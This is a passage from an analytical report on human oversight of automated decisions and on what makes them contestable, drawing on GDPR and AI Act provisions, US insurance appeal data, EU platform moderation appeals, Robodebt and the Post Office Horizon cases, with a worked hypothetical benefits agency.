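5. With that reassurance, agencies adopt flawed algorithms that they would otherwise have had to fix or reject, and they and their vendors can avoid responsibility for the harm.

Green concludes that policies requiring human oversight legitimise flawed systems. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, is an example. According to the EDPS, its providers relied on doctors to catch unsafe recommendations, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge them.

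When an automated system fails, an operator who had little control over it can still take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, while the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the company behind it. After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who was partly at fault, but not the company, which had designed her job.

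On Sterz and colleagues' account, such blame is often a mistake, because a person without causal power or adequate knowledge is not morally responsible for the outcome. Operators seem to take a similar view. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt that they had known less and contributed less to the crash than those with a choice. An organisation that relies on a powerless operator may therefore have an operator whom outsiders blame but who does not feel responsible.

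One reply to Green is that most of the evidence against human oversight concerns badly designed oversight. Sterz and colleagues warn against abandoning human oversight before working out what makes it effective. They describe one design, conformal prediction, in which the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The system acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. In some tasks, this made the joint decisions of person and system more accurate. The child protection trial is stronger evidence for the same point, because it measured injuries to children.

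Other replies focus on institutions. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, argue that human intervention "will not work without human governance". They want organisations to use the data protection impact assessments that the GDPR already requires to show that a human check is meaningful, both before introducing it and throughout the system's life. Levitina wants those assessments to cover the reviewers too, including their competence and performance. She warns that an organisation might otherwise comply with the letter of the law without protecting anyone.

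These replies concede much of Green's argument, and Green does not want unsupervised algorithms either. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting it. Lazcoz and de Hert's assessments could supply much of that evidence, although an agency that assesses itself has an interest in a favorable result.

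The dispute is then mainly about what to assume when nobody has tested the human check. Green's argument is convincing on this point. With the improved tool, the benefits agency could satisfy a rule that requires human review and more than double its errors by doing so. His claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too broad if it covers the social workers in the trial, who had information of their own and time to discuss it. An agency that claims this exception should have to show that its operators have similar information and time. If it can't, it should assess the tool as though nobody were checking it.

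## What makes a decision contestable

With its original tool, the benefits agency sends out 180 wrong refusals a month that its caseworkers have approved. Nobody at the agency knows which refusals are wrong, so claimants usually have to start the correction themselves. Whether they can succeed depends on much more than the letter telling them they may appeal.

### Six conditions

A decision is fully contestable only if all of these hold:

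- Notice: the affected person knows that there was a decision and that an AI system took part in it.
- Reasons: she gets reasons specific enough to dispute.
- Access: she can use the channel in time and at a cost she can bear.
- Review: her challenge reaches someone who is independent of the first decision and can change it.
- Remedy: if she is right, she gets what she should have had.
- Wider correction: the organisation uses the finding to correct similar cases.

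Suppose the tool misreads a claimant's £300 monthly wage as £3,000, and a caseworker confirms the refusal. If the claimant isn't notified, she may assume that her claim is still in the queue. If she gets a letter that says only "your income is too high", she may believe it. A letter that gives the £3,000 figure shows her the mistake, but she can't appeal if the deadline passed while she was in hospital. If she does appeal in time, a reviewer who sees only the tool's summary will see the same £3,000 and confirm the refusal again.

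Even if her challenge succeeds, the agency might pay her only from next month, leaving her with two months of rent arrears. And if nobody fixes the fault, the tool can also misread her next payslip and those of everyone else at her employer.

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, describes a similar chain of failures and requires that the person have evidence to test the reasons against and that the reviewer have clear standards for deciding who is right. Those standards should come from the law. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* argues that when a disability benefit depends on "medical necessity", applicants should be able to raise any factor relevant to that test, including ones the software leaves out. The reviewer should therefore apply the legal test, rather than check only whether the software followed its own criteria.

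Stewart also analysed 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the cases that had ended, people with some access to evidence won 101 of 109, and people with none won 1 of 11. That gap surely exaggerates the effect of access. Stewart coded all the cases alone, and counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims, which people with strong cases can do more easily. Stewart accepts that selection probably explains much of the association, and uses the cases to show where challenges fail. In six cases against online platforms, the plaintiffs had full access to evidence but still lost, because a US law, Section 230, shields platforms from liability.

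### Explanation, correction, intervention and override

An explanation gives someone an organisation's reasons for a decision, but the organisation chooses what to include. Stewart gives the example of a loan applicant who is told she has "insufficient credit history". She understands the refusal, but she can't check the history or compare herself with similar applicants. Stewart would let people submit altered inputs and see whether the result changes, without showing them the inside of the model. A claimant could then find out, for example, that a wage of £300 would have qualified her. This might also help a fraudster find the threshold, so it suits some decisions better than others.

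Computer scientists use "recourse" to mean a list of changes a person could make to get a different output. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) note in *Conceptualising Contestability* that recourse assumes the decision was correct. It makes no sense to advise the claimant to earn less when the decision overstated her income.

Correcting data is also different from contesting a decision. The agency could change £3,000 to £300 in its records and never reopen the refusal. In the Universal Credit case, employers had reported the claimants' pay accurately, so the claimants had no data to correct and had to challenge the calculation.

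Human intervention means that a person looks at the decision again. Draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, distinguishes this from human involvement in the original decision (*What are the ADM safeguards?*, 2026). The ICO also says that spot checks don't count as intervention, because the affected person does not start them. Most challenges require intervention, but it achieves little if the reviewer never hears the affected person's case.

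The operator's power to override a decision is separate from the claimant's ability to contest it. A caseworker can reverse a refusal without the claimant ever knowing there was one, and a claimant can win an appeal that the caseworker thinks should have failed.

### Law, procedure and design

Legal scholars, interviewers of affected people and designers of software have all written about contestability, and they tend to notice different conditions.

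Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, sort legal rights to contest along two axes. A contestation rule spells out the procedure in advance, including deadlines, while a contestation standard says only that people may contest and leaves the details to whoever applies it. The law may also provide a procedure alone, or add substantive grounds on which a challenge should succeed. This gives four types, shown here with invented wording for the benefits agency:

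| | Procedure alone | Procedure with grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Claimants may contest a refusal." | "Claimants may contest a refusal that is unreasonable." |
| Rule | "Claimants may appeal within 60 days, and the agency must reply within 14." | The same deadlines, plus: "The agency must reverse any refusal based on income the claimant did not receive." |

A rule that states the grounds for a challenge would help the claimant most, because she would know when to expect an answer and what she had to prove. But legislators can't list every kind of error in advance, and a standard can cover errors that nobody foresaw.

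Lyons and colleagues studied 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. They drew out a procedure that begins with notice of the decision and of the right to contest it, followed by an explanation, a way to start, and a review. Four policy choices come before this procedure: what people can contest, who can do so, who is accountable, and what type of review they get. Most submissions wanted to use the processes that already exist for human decisions. That seems sensible for a benefits appeal, though none described in detail how a person would start one. Most submissions came from academics and companies, so they are weak evidence of what claimants need.

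Kars Alfrink and colleagues (2022) offer a framework that covers the whole life of a system, from the business case to monitoring. As *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui, 2025) summarises it, the framework lists features of the software, such as explanations and a way to request human review, and practices around it, such as quality assurance and outside oversight. It is the most useful of the three for wider correction because it includes monitoring, and someone has to watch the system after an appeal succeeds. Hirsbrunner and colleagues want more attention to organisational culture and to the possibility of rejecting AI altogether.

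People affected by a decision rarely contest it alone. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, Yurrita Semperena (2025) interviewed people about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals and found that their ability to contest depended on help from officials and third parties. At the benefits agency, a claimant's ability to contest may therefore depend on whether the local advice charity has an appointment available. Yurrita Semperena's experiments also showed that explanations and appeals make a process seem fairer. But an appeal route could seem fair without correcting many errors, so perceived fairness is weak evidence that it corrects them.

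### A formal definition and a score

Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, offer a mathematical definition with three parts:

Contest(*A*) = *α* XLC + *β* SLC + *γ* min SR(*A*, *s*)

Here *A* is the AI system, *s* is a stakeholder, and *α*, *β* and *γ* are weights. XLC, explanation-level contestability, holds if every explanation leads to some action that its recipient can take. SLC, system-level contestability, holds if each stakeholder could challenge successfully in at least one possible case. SR is the success rate of a stakeholder's challenges, and the formula uses the lowest rate among stakeholders.

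Tying explanations to people's capabilities is an improvement, since an explanation in English doesn't help someone who can't read English. Taking the lowest success rate also prevents good results for claimants with lawyers from hiding bad results for everyone else. But the system-level part is much too easy to satisfy, because it requires only one winnable case per person and counts a challenge as successful even if it only triggers an audit. A claimant could therefore succeed and still be without money.

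For practical use, Moreira and colleagues propose the Contestability Assessment Scale. An organisation answers a questionnaire about eight properties, divides each score by its maximum, and multiplies by a weight. This is their example of a hospital system that helps radiologists read chest X-rays:

| Property | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Explainability | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 0.150 |
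| Openness to contestation | 0.12 | 1 of 2 | 0.060 |
| Traceability | 0.12 | 6 of 10 | 0.072 |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 | 1 of 1 | 0.120 |
| Adaptivity | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 | 2 of 10 | 0.014 |
| Explanation quality | 0.07 | 25 of 50 | 0.035 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.551 |

Patients in this example have no formal way to appeal, and the hospital does not actively tell them about their right to contest decisions. The system still scores more than half of the available marks. Its safeguards, which Moreira and colleagues call "minimal", earn full marks because safeguards are scored only as present or absent.

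Adding up the properties is the basic mistake, because a decision is contestable only if it meets every condition. A fully explainable and traceable system that nobody was allowed to challenge could still score 0.49. If notice, reasons, access, review and remedy each worked for 80 per cent of the people who reached that stage, the average would be 80 per cent, but only 33 per cent of wrongly refused people would get a remedy.

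The weights also encourage organisations to focus on changing the software. A package of changes that includes a formal appeal and telling patients their rights raises the hospital's total by only 0.071, to 0.622, whereas replacing the model with one that is explainable by design would add 0.150. A second package is reported to reach 0.927, but that total includes the full weight for openness even though the listed score is one out of two, so either the score or the total is wrong.

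The scale can show which features are missing and whether an organisation has added any since last year, but not how many wrong decisions get corrected. Organisations score themselves, and Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are subjective. Their underlying list of more than twenty criteria is more useful than the total score. It includes help from advocates, protection from retaliation and published reversal rates, all of which an outsider could check.

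### Article 22 and the credit cases

When the GDPR allows a solely automated decision because of a contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires the organisation at least to let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, these requirements do not apply, but that law must contain its own suitable safeguards. For most public benefits, the right to contest therefore depends on what the legislature wrote.

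An organisation could once hope to avoid Article 22 by buying scores from another company. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it worked, but withheld the factors and weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the decisions. The German court saw that this would leave a gap, because SCHUFA would owe her no explanation and the lender didn't have the information to give one.

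The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

The benefits agency's caseworkers confirm about 90 per cent of recommended refusals, so a court might well treat the tool's recommendation as the decision. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, collects rulings on this kind of review. In 2021 the Portuguese regulator examined software that scored students for likely cheating in exams. The university argued that its professors made the decisions, but the professors had no criteria for interpreting the scores, and the regulator thought they would generally approve them. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied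 Article 22 to Uber's dismissal of four drivers because the company could not show what its human reviewers had contributed.

A dispute over an Austrian phone contract worth €10 a month clarified how specific the reasons must be. The operator turned a customer down after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). Under the judgment, summarised in the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must explain which of her data it used and how, so that she can understand and challenge the decision. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result, which is the information the claimant with the misread payslip needs. If a company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the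 regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

Regulators have fined companies for explaining automated decisions poorly. Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) announced a €492,000 fine on a financial company in *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). The company's software had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit. *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000 Fine*, by the law firm Clyde & Co (2025), explains that the company then failed to give adequate reasons when customers asked. The fine would have been higher had the company not cooperated. Berlin's regulator had earlier fined a bank €300,000 for much the same failure, as IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision making* reports. Such fines may improve the explanations that later applicants receive, but they do not by themselves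 overturn a rejection.

### Article 86 and the UK rules

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers many decisions that fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, because it applies even when a person made the final decision. Someone significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Clyde & Co gave its starting date as 2 August 2026, but the high-risk duties have since been postponed to December 2027, which may delay this right too.

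Article 86 provides reasons, and perhaps notice, but no reviewer or remedy. Mike, drawing on the legal scholar Claudio Sarra, points out that if an organisation adds real human oversight, Article 22 no longer covers its decisions, so the people affected lose a right to contest and gain only a right to an explanation. Benefits claimants often have a separate appeal under national law, but a rejected job applicant may have no other recourse.

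In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. When a solely automated decision has significant effects, organisations must now provide information about it and let people make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The ICO's draft guidance, updated in March 2026, is more concrete than the GDPR's text. Reviewers must have authority to alter the decision, and should see the original data as well as anything the person submits. Organisations have one month to act on a request, plus two more if the case is complex.

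Three months is a long time to go without rent money. The draft also does not require organisations to find other people affected by a faulty system, although it tells them to monitor reviews because frequent reversals may reveal such a fault. Like Article 22, the UK safeguards do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved in the decision, so the caseworkers' involvement could exempt the agency's refusals.

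### Ranked low but never refused

Suppose the agency's tool also sorts claims by priority, and a claimant near the bottom waits six weeks. She receives no refusal, so she has no letter to dispute and no date from which an appeal period could run.

Mike suggests that in such cases, lowering someone's standing counts as a significant decision because it affects what the person is offered in future, whereas missing a single opportunity, such as one ride that Uber's software gives to another driver, does not. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court drew a similar distinction between Uber's ride allocation and the automatic fines that Ola, a rival, imposed on its drivers. Italy's regulator found that Deliveroo's ranking of riders, which controlled access to the busiest delivery slots, fell under Article 22.

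The distinction is sound in principle but hard for the affected person to use. A driver who misses ten rides can't tell whether he was unlucky or missed them all because of a low score. The organisation has to look for the pattern, since it holds the data. The agency could send a letter to anyone whose claim has waited longer than a set time, giving the reason and a right to have someone check the claim's priority. This remedy is more complicated than reversing a refusal, because moving one claim up the queue moves others down.

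### Harm too small for anyone to contest

If the tool required an unnecessary document from 1,000 self-employed claimants a month, and each spent £5 and an afternoon getting it, together they would lose £60,000 a year. Nobody would complain, because complaining would take longer than getting the document. Wider correction couldn't help, because it starts with a successful challenge.

Discrimination can be even harder to contest, because each person sees only her own result. In a US case that Stewart describes, a single rejected applicant would have had little evidence that iTutorGroup's hiring software screened out older people. The federal employment regulator showed that it did, using data on many applicants, and obtained a $365,000 settlement.

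Several submissions in Lyons and colleagues' study called for class actions, or a right for other bodies to bring challenges on people's behalf. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* argues for recognising several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. Such a right would need to come with access to aggregate data, because without it the group would be guessing. Some people also don't know they belong to an affected group. For example, people whose employers use the same payslip layout have no association to speak for them, so the deployer or an auditor has to look for faults without waiting for a complaint.

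### What an assessor should ask

Policies and letter templates show what an organisation intends. Most of the evidence below comes instead from testing the route for contesting a decision or following real cases through it.

| Subject | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Do people know that there was a decision and that AI took part? | Interviews with recent claimants, including those still waiting |
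| Reasons | Can someone find the error from the letter? | A test in which people like the claimants compare letters containing known errors with the original documents |
| Access | How much time and money does a challenge take? | Timed trial challenges, with and without an adviser, and records of challenges that people abandoned |
| Review | Will the reviewer notice a mistake and reverse it? | Written powers, access to original files, and the share of planted wrong refusals that reviewers reverse |
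| Remedy | When does the person receive everything owed? | Payment records showing arrears and the days from finding to payment |
| Wider correction | Who looks for similar cases? | A log linking each successful challenge to a search and to the other people repaid |
| Ranking | Can people contest a low priority or a long wait? | Waiting times by score, and the outcomes of requests to check them |
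| Group harm | Who can act if no individual will? | Results by group, and a named outside body with the data and the right to bring a challenge |

An assessor shouldn't accept a small number of complaints as an answer to any of these questions. The agency would receive few complaints if its decisions were good, but also if its letters were too vague for anyone to spot a mistake.

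## How often challenges correct wrong decisions

People choose whether to appeal, so those who do are not a random sample of everyone affected by an organisation's decisions. Organisations often cite appeal results as evidence about their decisions, but this selection means they can't conclude that the decisions are sound because few appeals succeed, or that the appeal system is catching the mistakes because most do.

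### The arithmetic of appeals

After the caseworkers' review, 1,795 of the benefits agency's monthly refusals stand, and 180 of them are wrong. Suppose 18 of the wrongly refused people appeal, along with 32 of the 1,615 people the agency rightly refused. An appeal panel reverses 15 of the wrong refusals and, by mistake, 3 of the right ones. The success rate for appeals is 18 out of 50, or 36 per cent.

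If 36 per cent of all the refusals were wrong, there would be about 646 wrong refusals, more than three times the true number. The success rate is just as misleading about how many errors the panel corrects, which is 15 out of 180, or 8 per cent. That share is the product of two rates:

share of errors corrected = (share of wrongly refused people who appeal) × (share of those appeals that succeed)

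Here, 10 per cent of wrongly refused people appeal, and the panel corrects 83 per cent of the wrong refusals it reviews, so about 8 per cent of wrong refusals are corrected. The panel does its job fairly well, but 162 of the wrongly refused people never reach it. The agency can't calculate the appeal rate or the panel's correction rate from its appeal records, because it doesn't know which of its refusals were wrong.

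The same success rate is compatible with very different situations:

| Situation | Wrong refusals | Appeals | Reversals | Success rate | Errors corrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The agency now | 180 | 50 | 18 | 36% | 8% |
| Five times as many people appeal | 180 | 250 | 90 | 36% | 42% |
| Five times as many refusals are wrong, with the same appeals | 900 | 50 | 18 | 36% | 2% |
| A charity talks 30 people out of hopeless appeals | 180 | 20 | 15 | 75% | 8% |

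In the last row, the success rate doubles but no more claimants are helped. An agency could also lower its rate, and so look more accurate, by encouraging hopeless appeals.

### Insurance refusals in the United States

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that provide Medicare, the US public health cover for older and disabled people. Many treatments need the insurer's approval beforehand, known as prior authorisation. In 2024, the latest year with full counts, insurers decided 52.8 million requests and fully or partly denied 4.1 million (7.7 per cent), according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients or their providers appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the appealed denials.

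That makes about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, so roughly nine denials in a hundred were reversed. Even if every appeal reached the right result, appeals could have corrected anywhere from less than 10 per cent of the wrong denials to all of them, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. The true share is presumably somewhere in between, but these counts can't narrow the range.

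According to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), six large insurers denied 12 per cent of standard requests in 2025 and reversed 67 per cent of the denials that people appealed. The 67 per cent is not directly comparable with the earlier 80.7 per cent, because the 2025 figures leave out smaller insurers and urgent requests. Only percentages are available for 2025, and insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals, so nobody can work out what share of all denials they reversed.

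Success rates also vary widely by type of care. The inspector general of the US health department examined requests for care after a hospital stay. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives the rates in the first three columns below, and the last column is the product of the second and third.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Denials reversed |
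|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Appeals against nursing facility denials were more than twice as likely to succeed as appeals against long-term care hospital denials, but the share of all denials that was reversed was similar for both.

A 95 per cent success rate for appeals is hard to explain if the first decisions were careful. HHS OIG's report on nursing facilities, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, concludes that insurers initially denied some people necessary care, and raises concerns about the denials that nobody appealed. But according to Healthcare Dive, the investigators also said they could not tell from their data whether denials were inappropriate.

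Insurers can have other reasons to reverse a denial. The first request may have lacked a document that the appeal supplied. In Medicare Advantage, a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its denial, and losing there hurts the plan's public star rating. KFF points out that an insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to grant them. This incentive helps patients who appeal. In Medicaid managed care and the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which have no automatic outside review, the 2025 success rates were 47 and 43 per cent respectively.

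A reversal also may not last. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) quotes the head of a nursing home chain who had helped residents appeal up to 12 times to continue their stays and said they won every time. Each win corrected one decision but did not stop the insurer from making the next one in the same way.

### How much of this is AI

Nobody knows how many of these denials involved AI. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 37 per cent of large health insurers said they used AI for prior authorisation. The paper adds that concrete evidence of how widely insurers use these tools, and how well they work, remains scarce. The survey is also a poor guide to Medicare Advantage because it focused on major medical and student plans, according to the *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning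 (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025) by NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators that ran the survey.

The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. Patients' families are suing UnitedHealth, alleging that it used the tool in place of doctors to deny care. The company told Becker's that naviHealth does not make adverse coverage decisions (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). In *The Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026), a March order from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, the judge postponed that question and made the company hand over documents about how the tool works. In May the court was still resetting deadlines for deciding whether the case could become a class action.

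The inspector general's figures don't settle the matter either. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of naviHealth's nursing-facility denials on appeal, only slightly more than the 95 per cent for all insurers and contractors. NaviHealth denied 14 per cent of requests, compared with 11 per cent where insurers reviewed requests themselves, but that difference could come from the tool, the staff or the patients. In its order, the Minnesota court also accepted that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term hospitals, the two types of care with by far the highest denial rates.

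### Platform moderation in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act lets people challenge an online platform's decision to remove or restrict their content, suspend their account, or leave up content that somebody reported. Platforms moderate with both software and staff, so the results of these challenges are not error rates for AI.

Users bring most challenges to the platform itself. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions this way in two years, and platforms reversed 30 per cent. A user who loses can go to one of eleven certified out-of-court bodies, which are free to use but can't bind the platform.

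One of them, Appeals Centre Europe in Ireland, made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) shows how much a success rate depends on what counts as a success. The centre disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of the cases where it could see the content. In 72 per cent of all cases, the platform never sent the content and the centre decided for the user by default. If those decisions count as successes, users won 88 per cent of the time.

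Default decisions do little for many users. More than 5,000 eligible disputes concerned suspended accounts, and the centre saw the relevant content in fewer than 150 of them. It says it hears every week from frustrated users who won their disputes but saw no practical result. Its decisions took 65 days on average, and it does not consistently learn whether platforms carry them out.

User Rights, a Berlin body, does track what platforms do after its decisions. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that it found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 per cent of concluded cases, many of them also for lack of information. Complainants got the result they wanted in 69 per cent of cases at TikTok and in fewer than 7 per cent at Meta's platforms. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in showing that platforms should cooperate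 more, but a gap that large between TikTok and Meta is hard to explain by the choice of measure.

A November 2026 study, summarised in the European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, lists five problem areas, including the implementation of decisions and how platforms tell users that dispute settlement bodies exist. Later that month, the Commission made Meta's promises of easier reporting and complaint systems legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Those promises concern Meta's own systems, so they may well lead to more complaints without making Meta follow an outside body's decisions.

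### Who appeals, and what they want

The number of appeals depends heavily on who gets help. The Appeals Centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. Between those months it started covering Instagram and account suspensions, and it attributes the March peak to user groups. The increase therefore doesn't show that platforms were making nine times as many mistakes.

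The money at stake may also affect which denials are appealed. KFF reports that in the traditional, government-run part of Medicare in 2022, 19.6 per cent of denials for non-emergency ambulance transport were appealed, compared with only 1.5 per cent for medical equipment. Yet 64 per cent of the equipment appeals succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the ambulance appeals. One possible reason is that an ambulance company with a regular passenger has enough income at stake to contest even weak cases, while a supplier may not bother to appeal over one piece of equipment.

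Mello and colleagues attribute the low number of insurance appeals partly to letters that patients struggle to understand. But clearer letters may not be enough to get people to appeal. For *The Appeal of Internal Review* (2003), David Cowan and Simon Halliday interviewed people whom English councils had refused help with homelessness. Some didn't know they could ask for a review. Others knew, but doubted that the council would change its mind or were too worn out to continue. The people in the most trouble may therefore be the least likely to appeal.

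A fee also deters people, which some economists see as useful. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, describe a laboratory game in which an outside appeal made platforms' decisions more accurate, but the result depended on complainants paying a fee that was refunded if they won. In practice the certified bodies charge users nothing, because a body that charged would lose cases to one that did not. Sullivan and colleagues, who write from their work with a platform industry group, worry that this rewards quantity over quality. They may be right about social media posts, but at the benefits agency even a refundable fee would exclude claimants left without money by a wrong refusal.

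In an experiment reported in *What's the Appeal?*, Henrietta Lyons and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between hypothetical reviews of an algorithm's decision. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part, and a quick answer. Their comments suggest that they wanted someone to understand their situation, but also that they expected a human to be more likely to decide in their favour. Wanting a favourable decision is reasonable, but it makes the popularity of a type of review weak evidence of its accuracy.

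*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) tested several ways of appealing a moderation decision and found that none made the system seem fairer or more trustworthy than having no appeal. Yurrita Semperena's experiments found the opposite, so the effect probably depends on the setting and on whether people believe anyone will consider their appeal.

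### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme had an appeal route, and people who used it won, but the scheme continued. Although it used fixed rules rather than AI, the failure would have been the same with a more sophisticated system.

From 2015 to 2019, the government compared the annual income in people's tax records with the fortnightly income they had declared while receiving benefits. If the two didn't match, it asked the person to explain the difference, often with payslips from jobs they had left years earlier. Previously, staff had often got pay records directly from employers. If the person didn't answer or couldn't find the documents, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

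Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, when she earned nothing. Her annual income was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The software would apply that average even to the fortnights in which she had truthfully declared no earnings, and calculate that the government had overpaid her for half a year.

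The law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, which an average can't establish. The government also had to show that a debt existed, but in practice Robodebt shifted that burden by making people disprove debts the government hadn't established.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. He made several more such rulings that year. The department did not appeal them to the tribunal's higher level, where a decision would have been public. It complied with each ruling but kept sending notices to other people. The tribunal did not publish first-level rulings, so people with averaged debts could not easily learn that others had won.

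The department could avoid a ruling in court in a similar way. When Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, brought a case in early 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left the judge with little to decide. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken, sued a few months later. That September, while her case was under way, the government's Solicitor-General advised that averaging was not a sound basis for a debt. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone. Days later, 32 months after Carney's first ruling, it agreed to a Federal Court order that Amato's debt was invalid.

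A class action then established that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government agreed to refund the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million on top. In September 2025, after a Royal Commission had shown how much officials knew, it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

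Some of the reforms address the failure directly. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, has to publish decisions that raise significant points of law or affect government policy. Parliament also restored the Administrative Review Council, which looks for systemic problems. Publication would probably have shortened Robodebt, because lawyers could have cited Carney's rulings within weeks. But a published ruling mostly helps people who appeal later, so the agency still has to look for the people who didn't appeal.

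### When the records count as proof

People who got as far as the tribunal in Robodebt could win, but in the UK Post Office cases the courts often started by assuming that the computer was right.

From 1999, subpostmasters, who ran local post offices, kept their accounts on Horizon, a system built by Fujitsu that also contained no AI. When Horizon wrongly showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded that they cover it, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. More than 900 people were convicted in cases that involved Horizon data.

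Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before using its records as evidence. Parliament then repealed that rule, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was working unless there was evidence otherwise. The presumption saves time when the record is a routine phone bill, but it was nearly impossible for a subpostmaster to overcome because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs.

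Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, rang the helpline dozens of times about unexplained shortfalls. The Post Office sued him, and he had to represent himself. In 2007 the High Court held that, since he had signed the accounts, he had to show they were wrong. It ordered him to pay about £26,000, and he faced about £321,000 in legal costs.

A joint case by 555 people, who could pay for experts and obtain Fujitsu's records, changed the outcome. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could and did cause shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by law in 2024. In early 2025, a quarter of a century after the presumption took effect, the government asked for evidence on changing it.

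A presumption like this also distorts the success rate. Suppose the benefits agency's panel started trusting the tool's record of a claimant's income, and so reversed only 3, instead of 15, of the 18 wrong refusals it saw. With the same 3 mistaken reversals, the success rate would fall from 36 to 12 per cent. The agency could present the fall as proof that its decisions had improved.

### Measures an assessor can use

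An assessor should begin with the refusals that nobody appealed, since this is the only way to estimate how many errors appeals miss. The agency has 1,745 of these a month. If experienced staff decided a random 200 of them again from the original documents, they would find about 19 wrong. That implies that about 100 to 230 of the unappealed refusals are wrong. The panel reversed 18 refusals, so appeals correct roughly 7 to 15 per cent of the errors. This estimate is slightly high because 3 of the reversals were mistakes, but it is accurate enough to show that most errors go uncorrected.

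The agency should pay everyone in this sample whose refusal turns out to be wrong, because it would be hard to justify finding 19 households without money and using them only as data.

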